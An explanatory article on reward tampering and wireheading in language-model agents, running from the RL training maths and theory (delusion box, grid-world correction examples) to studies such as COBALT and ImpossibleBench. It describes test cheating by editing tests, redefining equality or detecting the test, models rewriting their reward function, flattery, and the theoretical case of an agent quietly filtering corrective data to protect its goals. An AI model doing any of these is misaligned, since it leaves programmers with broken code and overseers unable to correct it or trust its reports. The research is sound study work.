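# Do deployed language-model agents have a reward signal to tamper with?

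## How language models are trained with reward, and what is left of it in use

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can run commands or edit files as well as answer questions. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a training program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more common. An old worry about reinforcement learning is wireheading, in which an agent gains control of its own reward signal and neglects the task it was built for.

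"Reward" here means a number that a training process uses to make a model's outputs more or less likely in future. The "grader" is whatever assigns that number, such as a test suite, a person or another model. People who worry about reward tampering assume that the agent keeps receiving reward, but most language models receive it only during training, not in use. Whether a particular agent has a reward signal to tamper with depends on where in its training and use a score still has an effect.

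### Weights, prompts and sampling

A model consists of weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Kimi K2.5, the model on which the software company Cursor built its coding agent Composer 2, has 1.04 trillion weights, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Training changes these numbers, while ordinary use calculates with them without changing them.

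The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The prompt is the text it starts from, typically standing instructions from the developer followed by the user's request. The context window is the most text the model can take into account at once. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models keep learning, describes the window as the fastest place to put information and the most volatile, since whatever falls outside it is lost.

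To produce an answer, the computer draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, write the step like this:

$$y^{k+1} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y^{\le k})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^{\le k}$ is the part of the answer produced so far, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$ (the "policy" in the literature). The next token depends on the text so far, the weights, and random sampling.

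### From predicting text to earning reward

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and, at each position, adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which does little except continue text. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

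Part of that further training is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to predict those responses token by token, much as in pretraining. There is still no reward, because the model learns to copy the examples and nobody scores the responses it writes itself.

Reinforcement learning does score the model's own writing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people look at pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Lambert gives the quantity that its training pushes down:

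$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $y_c$ is the answer people chose, $y_r$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the two answers get equal scores, the quantity is 0.69, and if the chosen one scores two points higher, it falls to 0.13. After training on enough comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no person has read, and it then scores the language model's answers during training.

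When a program can check a task's answers, developers can replace the reward model with a rule. For a sum, the rule might compare the final number with the known solution, and for code, it might run the tests. Wolfe points out in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* that the rest of the procedure stays much the same either way: developers sample prompts, generate answers with the current model, score them, and update the model.

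Agents are also trained this way, but the attempts being scored are longer. Cursor has the model attempt a coding task several times, making many tool calls in each attempt, and scores each attempt for correctness, succinctness and good engineering practice. It also penalizes annoying habits, such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. The final reward applies to every token the model produced during the attempt, including the summaries it wrote for itself when the work exceeded its context window.

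### One update, with numbers

The simplest reinforcement-learning method for language models is the policy gradient. For a prompt $x$ and a sampled answer $y$ with reward $r(y)$, the training program changes the weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, A(y) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad A(y) = r(y) - \bar r(x)$$

The gradient term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction to move the weights to make this answer more likely. The advantage $A(y)$ is how much better the answer scored than the model's average on that prompt, $\bar r(x)$. The weights move along the gradient if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step; Shafayat and colleagues used one millionth.

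Suppose a toy model has a single weight $w$ and can answer the prompt "What is 17 × 3?" only with 51 or 41. It answers 51 with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$. At the starting value of $w$, −0.847, the probability is 0.30 for 51 and 0.70 for 41. The training program samples two answers and happens to get one of each. The grader gives 51 a reward of 1 and 41 a reward of 0.

One common way to compute the average, which Lambert calls "leave one out", is to take the mean reward of the *other* answers to the same prompt. The program then compares each answer's reward with that mean. With two answers, it compares each one's reward with the other's.

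| Answer | Probability before | Reward | Advantage | Gradient of log-probability | Advantage × gradient | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 − 0 = +1 | +0.70 | +0.70 | 0.41 |
| 41 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −0.30 | +0.30 | 0.59 |

The two products average 0.50. With a learning rate of 1 (far too large for a real model, but convenient here), $w$ rises from −0.847 to −0.347, and the probability of 51 rises from 0.30 to 0.41. The penalty on 41 and the bonus on 51 both increased $w$.

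The training program held the reward of 1 in memory and used it only to set the size and sign of a change to $w$. It never turned the reward into text, so the next time the prompt comes up, the model's input will again be exactly "What is 17 × 3?". Lambert's code shows this in the line `loss = -(seq_log_probs * advantages).mean()`, which multiplies the advantages by log-probabilities that the model has already computed from text alone.

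The update also does not check the arithmetic. If the answer key is wrong and the grader rewards 41 instead, every sign flips, $w$ falls to −1.347, and the probability of the right answer drops from 0.30 to about 0.21. Whoever controls the grader's output during training controls which way the weights move. If both answers earn a 1, both advantages are zero and the weights do not change, even though the reward is high.

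Researchers dispute whether models trained this way come to want reward, and the update rule is compatible with either answer.

### One request to a frozen agent

A frozen model is one whose weights do not change while people use it. Suppose a programmer asks a frozen coding agent to fix a failing test. The software around the model, called scaffolding, first assembles a prompt. Cursor lists the parts of Composer 2's prompt as a system message, a specification of how to write tool calls, recent file information, the user's past messages and the current task.

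The model generates a tool call, one token at a time, asking to run the test. It cannot run anything itself, so the scaffolding executes the command and appends the output to the text, say an error about a date format. The model continues from this longer text, generating an edit to a file and then a second call to run the test. The command prints "1 passed", the scaffolding appends that too, and the model writes a short message telling the programmer what it changed. The model's weights do not change during the session.

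Cursor writes the choice of each action as a formula, which in shortened form is

$$a_i \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the agent's next action and $h_i$ is the session so far: the prompt, everything the agent has already done and whatever the tools sent back. The expression has no term for reward. It describes training as well as use, since in training the reward arrives only after the last action. The company trains the model inside the same scaffolding that customers get, in environments built to resemble real sessions as closely as it can manage, though it does vary some tools between the two. So an agent in training and an agent at work can face nearly identical text. What separates them is whether, once the attempt is over, a program computes a score and changes the weights.

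The message "1 passed" is a tool result, though it can look like a reward and an agent could obtain it by deleting the test's contents. It affects what the model writes next in the session, but if the weights are frozen and no record is kept, it has no effect after the session ends.

### What "deployed" can mean

The frozen request is the cleanest case. People also apply the word "deployed" to systems that keep something from one request to the next.

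With *fixed weights* and nothing else, each session starts from scratch, and no score from one can reach another.

A developer can add *stored memory* to a model whose weights are fixed. The scaffolding saves notes outside the model and puts relevant ones into later prompts. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem tested this in *Learning on the Job* (2026) on 97 simulated customer-service tasks in banking, with four attempts at each. After every attempt, the agent was told whether it had succeeded and wrote itself a rule for next time. With fixed weights, Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as it did without memory, and 2.6 times as often when it was also shown the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and their verdicts came from a benchmark that is never wrong, while few workplaces have feedback that reliable. Still,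 the experiment shows that a score can enter a model's input and change its behaviour in later sessions while its weights stay fixed. This is not reward in the sense above, but it does give an agent something lasting to influence, particularly where the agent writes the notes. Their software accepted notes only after an attempt had ended, to keep confident mistakes made mid-conversation out of the store.

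Under *periodic retraining*, the model stays frozen during every session, but the developer collects records of use, trains a new version on them and releases it. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts the interval at weeks to months. A user's thumbs-up doesn't change the model that produced the response, but it may become part of the reward for that model's successor. Cursor's retraining of its coding model on user feedback is an example.

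The last arrangement is *weight updates during use*, which does not always involve a reward. Some of the methods that Hou and colleagues survey adjust the weights while the model processes a long document, by training it to predict the document's next tokens, and nothing in that procedure scores the model's behaviour. Another method in their survey, TTRL, does use reward. The model answers an unlabelled question many times, the most common answer is treated as correct, and answers that match it earn the reward. An agent running under TTRL would therefore have a reward signal during use, determined by its own outputs.

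Deployed models today usually have fixed weights, and developers release new versions at intervals. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) gives the standard sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and says that frontier models do not yet learn during use at scale. In July, Tablan and colleagues similarly described agents as built on models whose weights change "infrequently, if at all" once in service. Neither source surveyed the industry, but developers have a reason to keep weights fixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which proposes a way for released models to keep learning, identifies loss of certification as the main drawback of updating weights, because benchmark reports, security reviews and integration tests all refer to one particular set of weights and an update invalidates them together.

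Outsiders have few ways to check which arrangement a product uses. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges that companies disclose little about how often they update their models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public knows least about systems that companies run only internally. A frozen model gives the same kind of answers whether its developer later deletes the session or trains on it, so finding out which happened requires the developer's records of where the session data went.

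## What tampering with reward or rewriting goals could mean for a language model

### Rats and the delusion box

In the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds aimed an electrode at one part of a rat's brain and hit another. *James Olds*, a memoir by Thompson (1999), reprints Olds's account. The experimenter gave the rat's brain a mild shock whenever it walked into one corner of a large box, and the rat kept returning to that corner. Later the experimenters withheld its food for 24 hours, then put it on a T-shaped platform with food in both arms and a shock available halfway along the right one. The rat stopped at the halfway point and never reached the food.

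*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that electrical stimulation of certain brain regions could reinforce behavior in rats. In further experiments, rats could shock their own brains by pressing a lever. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) gave the highest rate as 7,000 presses an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours before it slept. Well-fed rats crossed a grid that shocked their feet to reach the lever, and they put up with more pain than rats that had gone a day without food would accept for a meal. The effect depended on the electrode's position, and some rats with electrodes farther forward in the brain pressed much more slowly when they had the lever all day.

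The experimenters had wired the lever to the brain, so the rats did not have to break into anything. The rats were also still learning while they pressed. When the experimenter cut the current, a rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep, whereas a model with frozen weights cannot lose a habit when the reward stops.

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which artificial agents would short-circuit themselves if they could. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that sits between an agent and the world and runs any program the agent gives it:

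$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

Here $o^e_t$ is what the world sends at time $t$, $d_t$ is the agent's program, and $o_t$ is what the agent receives. The reinforcement-learning agent in their model reads its reward, a number from 0 to 1, from $o_t$ and picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward. It can therefore load a program that always sets the reward to 1. Ring and Orseau calculate that it will do so once it puts the probability that such a box exists above $1/(2-\bar r)$, if not sooner, where $\bar r$ is the reward it expects without the box. An agent that expects 0.5 without the box will switch by the time the probability passes two in three. An agent that expects 0.9 may not switch until the probability reaches about 0.91.

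An agent built to predict its inputs would also use the box, to make those inputs predictable. An agent built to learn as much as possible about the world would not keep using the box, because it hides the world. Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code too. They argue that, in a simplified case, the reward-maximising agent then behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because any change to the code would end the stream of 1s.

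The argument about reward applies only to an agent that receives reward in its input and plans to get more of it. By default, reinforcement learning gives a language model neither the reward input nor the planning, because the reward never appears in the model's text. Learning to predict text also doesn't turn a language model into the prediction-seeking agent, because the developer fixes the pretraining text in advance and the model cannot make it easier to predict.

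### What an agent could interfere with

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the possibilities by which part of the reward process the agent changes. A designer has some intended reward in mind, and builds a program that computes an observed reward from information about the world:

$$R_t = R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

$S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ stands for the settings of the reward program at that moment.

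*Tampering with the reward function* means changing the program that computes the reward, or changing its settings. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.

*Tampering with the feedback* is possible when people's corrections train or update the reward program. For example, a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to send itself one that permanently sets its reward to the maximum. Everitt and colleagues classify this as a form of reward-function tampering because it changes the reward function.

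*Tampering with the inputs* means giving the program false information without changing the program itself. Their example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

Tampering means raising a score by changing how it is produced, collected or recorded. Specification gaming raises a score through an unintended solution and leaves the measuring process intact. A coding agent that edits the tests is tampering, while one that writes a program that works only on the tests' inputs is gaming the specification. The term "reward hacking" covers both. Wireheading is the extreme case of tampering, though writers differ in how broadly they use the word. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) applies it to any manipulation of the measurement and proves that an agent whose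 reward is the grade it gives itself does best by always giving itself the top grade.

To tell whether an agent's actions are tampering, someone first has to specify which part of the world counts as the reward function and what the designer assumed about it, as Everitt and colleagues point out. If a programmer asks an agent to update an outdated test, editing the test is the job, but the same edit is tampering if the programmer is relying on the test to find out whether the agent succeeded.

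### Why an agent might leave its reward function alone

It seems that any agent maximising reward would want to set its reward function to "always maximum". Whether it would depends on which function it uses to judge the result. At time $k$, an agent might add up future rewards in either of these ways:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The left-hand sum adds up the rewards the agent will actually receive, under whatever settings apply at the time. The right-hand sum scores the same future using the agent's current settings, so an agent that uses it gains nothing by planning to change the settings to raise its later rewards.

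*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function, its measure of how good an outcome is, with one that always returns 1. If it judges the future by the utility function it will have then, it makes the change and no longer has any reason to play well. If it judges by its present function and foresees the effects of the change, it predicts that it would win fewer games and leaves the function alone. The paper proves a general version of this for an idealised, perfectly rational agent. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar result by assuming that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement, whereas the 2016 proof also covers ties.

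A small grid world shows a drawback of this protection. The designer wants the agent to push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The reward program starts out wrong, giving +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. A user in the grid corrects it if the agent walks past, and the agent can flip either reward itself by standing on a particular tile. Everitt and colleagues work out what different agents would do. The rewards below assume two rocks, one diamond and room for all of them in the goal area.

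| How the agent plans | What it does | Observed reward per step at the end | Intended reward per step at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the rewards it will receive | Sets both values to +1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| By its present settings, allowing for how a change would alter its later actions | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
| By its present settings, as if they would govern all its later actions | Lets the user correct it, and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

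The agent in the middle row never changes its reward function, and it does worst by the designer's standard because it protects a mistake from correction. The agent in the last row has no reason to avoid the correction, because its plans ignore how the correction will affect its later choices.

The protection has other gaps. An agent that doesn't foresee the effects of changing itself is indifferent to such changes and may damage itself by accident. The proofs also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other people could read the function, the agent might change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. An agent that leaves its function alone may still tamper with the inputs. For example, the chess agent could alter the program that reports the state of the board. Yampolskiy surveyed the proposed solutions in *Utility function security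 in artificially intelligent agents* and concluded that wireheading remained an unsolved problem for self-improving agents above a certain capability.

Policy-gradient training updates a language model using the reward it actually received. If an agent in training edits its grader to return 1 instead of 0, the update can therefore reinforce the edit along with the rest of the attempt. A developer can guard against this by scoring each attempt with a clean copy of the grader, stored where the agent cannot change it. Everitt and colleagues expect that sufficiently capable agents would find ways around most such barriers, so they prefer agents with no incentive to try.

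### Tampering with and without frozen weights

Their analysis concerns agents that keep learning while they act. They expected many of the results to carry over to systems that gather data and learn in separate phases, but left the details to later work. Language models mostly learn in separate phases, so each form of tampering means something different before and after the weights are frozen.

| What the agent changes | During training | In use, with frozen weights |
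|---|---|---|
| The reward function | It edits the tests or the scoring script that produce its reward | No reward function is running, though the agent may be able to edit a test whose result it sees |
| The inputs | It writes a false log, and the grader scores the log | The false log can mislead a user or reviewer, but changes no weights |
| The feedback | It wins raters over with confident wrong answers, and the reward model learns to prefer such answers | This means something only if the developer keeps ratings or transcripts to train a later version |

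The "1 passed" in the earlier coding session was a run-time score, a number or verdict that the agent sees while it works but that doesn't change its weights. Emptying the test file to get that message is tampering, and the programmer may ship broken code because of it, but the agent, whose weights are frozen, gets no reward for it.

The frozen agent lacks a complete reward channel, which is the path from an agent's behaviour, through whatever measures it, to a number that changes the agent's weights or decides which version is kept. The whole path exists during training, but in the frozen session it stops at the measurement.

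Ratings can affect which behavior stays in deployment without any change to the weights, because a company can use them to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a company runs two frozen models side by side for a month and keeps the one with the higher average customer rating. If one model gets better ratings by telling customers that their problem is solved when it isn't, the company keeps that model, and someone looking only for weight updates would miss the effect of the ratings.

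### What goal rewriting could refer to

Goal rewriting means that an agent changes what it or its successor will pursue. In the theoretical models, the agent can do this by replacing its utility function. A language model has no separate utility function. Its behavior depends on its weights and the text in its context, so rewriting its goals has to mean changing one of these or changing the next model's training.

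A frozen agent can edit its own instructions or memory files whenever its scaffolding lets it write to a file that later sessions load. A coding agent might delete the line "run the full test suite before finishing" from its standing instructions, and the next session would start without that rule. This may not count as self-modification in the sense of Everitt and colleagues (2016). They treat a learning algorithm whose responses change with experience as a single fixed policy applied to a growing history, and a frozen model with a growing memory fits the same description. The distinction matters little to the user, since the next session will behave differently either way. The change is easy to undo if someone kept the old file.

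A frozen chatbot cannot change its weights by writing text. An agent with access to fine-tuning tools could train a modified copy of itself, which would give the copy new goals but leave the original agent unchanged.

An agent could shape its successor's training data even if its own weights stay frozen, but some of what it writes must reach a later training run. This happens when a developer periodically retrains on saved sessions, or asks a model to write or filter training examples. The agent's influence depends on what share of the data comes from it and what the developer removes.

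An agent that changes the scoring script for a future training run changes what that run will reward. This both tampers with the reward and rewrites the goal, like flipping the tiles in the grid. If the agent's own weights are frozen, any reward goes to a later model.

An agent that plans by its present goals has a reason to keep them as they are. If a language model had stable goals and planned ahead for them, the theory suggests it would try to prevent changes to them, for example by quietly dropping corrective examples from a successor's dataset. Everitt and colleagues count blocking an update to the reward function as a form of tampering. The proofs assume a perfectly rational agent that knows exactly what each modification would do, and they do not establish that any language model has such goals.

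### Selection and pursuit

A language model could tamper without aiming at reward. Suppose that in one training attempt out of a thousand, a coding agent happens to skip a failing test and the grader gives it full marks. The update makes skipping slightly more likely, so it happens more often in later attempts and earns more reward. After enough rounds, the model routinely skips failing tests. Selection by the update rule is enough to produce this habit, even if the model has no idea that a grader exists.

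A model is reward-seeking if it forms some idea of what its grader rewards and chooses its actions accordingly. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) treats reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis about trained models because the goal is simple and the model doesn't have to reason its way to it through other aims. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that selecting a model for reward does not by itself make it pursue reward.

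There is good evidence that reinforcement learning makes gaming more common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open-source models and found that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised the rate of specification gaming by between 32% and 170%. At those rates, a model that gamed 10 tasks in 100 before the training would game between about 13 and 27 afterwards. Telling models not to exploit particular features of their environment, or giving them a way to abandon an impossible task, substantially reduced the gaming but did not end it. The study looked at behaviour at deployment, so gaming can continue without a live reward. Selection easily explains this, since a habit stored in the weights stays there after the rewards stop. But a model that had learned to pursue reward, and could not tell whether anyone was scoring it, might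 behave the same way.

There is less evidence of models tampering with the reward function itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable environments. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function in less than 1% of attempts, although nobody had trained them to do so. Retraining them not to game the earlier environments didn't completely stop this, and neither did training them to be harmless. The review cautions that the researchers designed the series to encourage gaming, so the result shows that the behaviour can arise but gives little indication of how often it would under ordinary training. The result also doesn't establish whether the models were pursuing reward. Rewriting a reward function that no training task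 had involved looks more like pursuing reward than a habit of skipping tests does, but a broad learned tendency to cheat wherever possible would also produce it.

Whether a frozen model has learned a habit or pursues reward matters for predicting what it will do next. A habit should appear in situations like those where it was rewarded, whether or not anyone is scoring the model. A model that pursues reward might exploit a scoring system it had never met before, and might behave well if it became convinced that nobody was scoring it.

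### Four questions to put to any system

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an incentive to cause an event if it can do so and the event raises its reward. They draw an arrow from each possible cause to its effect. If no chain of arrows runs from the agent's actions through a given part of the reward process to the reward, the agent has no incentive to tamper with that part. If there is such a chain, an incentive is possible but not certain. Tracing the chain for a deployed language model means answering four questions.

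1. *Is there a signal?* Look for anything that scores the system's behaviour, including test results, user ratings, verdicts from other models and benchmark scores.
2. *Does it change the current run, the weights or the choice of version?* A run-time score affects only the current run unless someone stores it. A score that changes weights or decides which version survives completes a reward channel.
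3. *Can the agent raise it without doing the task?* It might do so by tampering or by specification gaming, and the answer depends on what the agent can write to and on how easily it can fool the grader.
4. *Does anything independent check it?* The check has to come from something the agent cannot influence in the same way, such as a hidden set of tests or an expert who looks at the work itself.

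A chatbot with frozen weights, no tools and no memory receives no reward if its operator deletes each conversation and never uses conversations to choose between models. A user may type "great answer" or "4 out of 10", which is a run-time score because it becomes part of the text and affects the replies that follow. Its effect ends when the conversation does.

The chatbot can raise this score without doing the task, by flattering the user or sounding sure of a wrong answer. Often there is no independent check unless the user looks the answer up. Bad medical advice can harm a user who acts on it even if the model's weights are frozen. But the user's praise doesn't train the model or affect which version is kept, so the chatbot has no reward signal to tamper with. If it flatters people, it most likely learned to do so in earlier training, when raters or a reward model may have scored flattery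 highly.

This answer holds only while the operator deletes the conversations. If the operator starts training the next version on them and on users' ratings, flattery can earn that version reward.

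## Looking for scores the agent can see while it works

A coding agent receives many more scores than a chatbot does. Test results come back after each command, a second model may comment on a draft, a benchmark may display a running total of points, and a notes file may hold ratings from earlier jobs. All of these enter the session as text, which the model uses to calculate its next action. If the latest line shows that 3 of 12 tests failed, the model is more likely to make another edit and less likely to close with a cheerful message. Deleting that line would change these probabilities without changing the model's weights.

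A developer can find these scores by reading everything the scaffolding shows the model, including tool results and files loaded from earlier sessions. It is harder to find out what each score is used for afterwards, because one scoring program can have several uses. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes three uses for reward models: guiding or choosing a fixed model's answers, filtering training text for a later model, and supplying the reward in reinforcement learning.

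| What happens to the score | What it can change | Reward channel? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads it and the operator deletes the session | The rest of the session | No |
| Software uses it to pick the best of several answers | Which answer the user gets | No |
| The agent saves it in a notes file | Later sessions | No, though the effect lasts |
| The developer uses it to choose between versions of the agent | Which version stays in use | Yes |
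| A training program uses it | The weights | Yes |

Two versions of an agent can differ only in their instructions. Suppose a company tries five instruction files with the same frozen model and keeps the file whose agent passes the most tests. If one file happens to encourage cheating on the tests, the company may keep it because the cheating raised its score. The test results are part of a reward channel because the company uses them to choose which file to keep.

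### Putting rewards in the prompt

Frozen models can improve with nothing to go on but a number. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, had a model attempt a task, added the attempt and its score to the next prompt with the label "Reward", and asked the model to try again. The model got no explanation of what it had done wrong. They call this in-context reinforcement learning and write the choice of action as

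$$A_t \sim \pi_{\theta_*}(S_t, C_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the current text, $C_t$ is the growing record of attempts and rewards, and $\theta_*$ stands for weights that stay fixed. The score appears in the text and never changes the weights, so it is a run-time score.

One of the tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played the game and, under a separate prompt, also graded each step from 0 (the remaining numbers cannot reach 24) to 3 (they surely can). Suppose the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. Beginning with 4 + 9 leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24, so that step should get a 0. Beginning with 13 − 9 leaves 4, 4 and 10, and (10 − 4) × 4 is 24, so that step should get a 3. The next prompt would contain both openings and their scores. In the most successful version, the model was told alternately to try something new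 and to give the best answer in light of the highest-scoring attempts.

When the model gave its own attempts numerical scores and could see them, it solved 90% of 100 puzzles at least once in 50 attempts each. It solved 49% when its attempts were independent, and 47% when it wrote criticism of its attempts instead of scoring them. A separate program checked the arithmetic and the model never saw the results, so the gain was real even though the model had graded itself. In another task, GPT-4.1 mini ran simulated science experiments and received points from the simulation for completing subgoals. It finished about 20% ahead of the alternatives.

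Song and colleagues set every reward to zero to test whether the numbers themselves mattered, and performance dropped. Performance was also much worse when they left the rewards out and only asked for a different answer each time. A tester can run the same check on a deployed agent by replacing a score with a constant and seeing whether the agent's later actions change.

The method did not always do best. When Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, could reason at length before answering, it solved 80% of a set of competition mathematics problems with rewards in its prompt and 83% with written self-criticism. In a further test, the models tried to reproduce the abstracts of papers published after their training ended, and their scores kept rising over 200 attempts. That suggests the rewards gave the models information they lacked. But the scores measured how much of the real abstract appeared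 in the answer, which can also rise because the answer gets longer.

Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning emerges inside the frozen model, because its behaviour has the features one would expect of reinforcement learning. A more modest reading is that a model can use a list of scored attempts as it would use any other evidence about a puzzle. Their main prompts also told the model what to do with the rewards, so a different kind of test is needed to find out whether a model pursues a score that nobody has asked it to raise.

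The model in these experiments had no way to alter its scores, so there was no tampering. But the set-up removes one difference between a language model and Ring and Orseau's agent, which reads its reward from its input. A model that could edit the record could give itself a score of 3 for 4 + 9. With frozen weights, the edit would only make its prompt misleading, and its next attempts would probably repeat the same failed approach.

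### When the score is wrong

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how false feedback affects a model. Their paper, *COBALT*, mainly presents a method for training models to revise code over several turns, but it includes an experiment on 184 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. Each problem had a few public tests, whose results the model could receive as feedback, and a larger set of hidden tests. The researchers swapped the expected answers of two public tests. For a program that doubles a number, for example, the expected answers might become 10 for an input of 2 and 4 for an input of 5.

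The model wrote a program. The software then showed it one public test the program had failed, and the model revised its work, up to eight times. The hidden tests stayed correct and measured whether the program really worked.

| Model | Correct at first attempt | After one revision | After eight revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 51.2% |
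| Qwen3 8B | 38.7% | 34.3% | 34.7% |

GPT-5 tended to break its program when it saw a wrong test and repair it when it saw a correct one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 accumulated errors. On the original problems, which had correct tests, Claude kept improving as it revised, so the wrong tests probably caused its decline.

The researchers then collected every revision in which the model had just seen a wrong test and changed a failing program into one that passed it. GPT-5 sorted these revisions into types, and its labels matched theirs on 47 of 50 examples. For most models, the most common type was a program that solved a different problem from the one in the instructions. Programs that simply contained the wrong answer for that one input were relatively rare.

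None of this is tampering, because the models could not alter the tests. Writing the wrong answer into the program for a single input is specification gaming. The most common type of change is harder to classify, because some of these changes may be honest mistakes. A human programmer who is told that a correct program failed a test may well decide that they misread the question, and the models may have erred in the same way. The paper calls all of these changes "reward hacking".

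In COBALT's training runs, the model sees a run-time score, the result of a public test, but its reward depends mainly on hidden tests whose results it doesn't see. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, Qwen3 8B followed a wrong test in 855 revisions, up from 229. When Chen and colleagues added examples with false feedback to the training, the number was 85. That model improved from 47.7% to 50.5% over eight revisions despite the wrong tests, while the version trained without those examples fell from 47.0% to 41.4%. This is probably because the hidden tests were still correct, so a model that followed a wrong test in training lost reward.

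### Tests that only cheating can pass

In the COBALT experiment, the model could change only its own program. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) let agents read and edit the tests as well. They took coding tasks from LiveCodeBench, which has self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, which has bugs from real software projects, and altered the tests to contradict the written task. In one problem, the correct count was 2 but the altered test required 3. The instructions told agents to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed had cheated.

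GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, and on 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong value. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their cheating rates are a poor guide to current models, and the methods they used are more informative.

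| Method | Example | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the test | Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a test's condition so that its program would pass | Tampering |
| Redefining "equal" | GPT-5 returned an object that counts as equal to any text | Closer to tampering |
| Keeping a count | Claude Sonnet 3.7's program gave a different answer the second time a test called it | Specification gaming |
| Recognising the test | GPT-4.1's program looked for a name used in the test and returned what the test expected | Specification gaming |

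Redefining "equal" is a borderline case. The agent leaves the test file unchanged, but the comparison inside it now returns true whatever text the test expects, so the test no longer measures anything.

Which safeguard works depends on how the model cheats. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79% of their cheating by editing tests. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of cases. Making the tests read-only therefore helped a lot with Claude Opus 4.1 but left the other methods available. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but also worsened performance on the original, solvable tasks.

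Cheating rates also depended on the instructions. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest prompt and 1% under the strictest. The loosest prompt told the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so some of the behavior counted as cheating may have been a choice between conflicting instructions. On the harder SWE-bench tasks, a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Giving it a way to stop and ask for a human lowered the rate to 9%, but the same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

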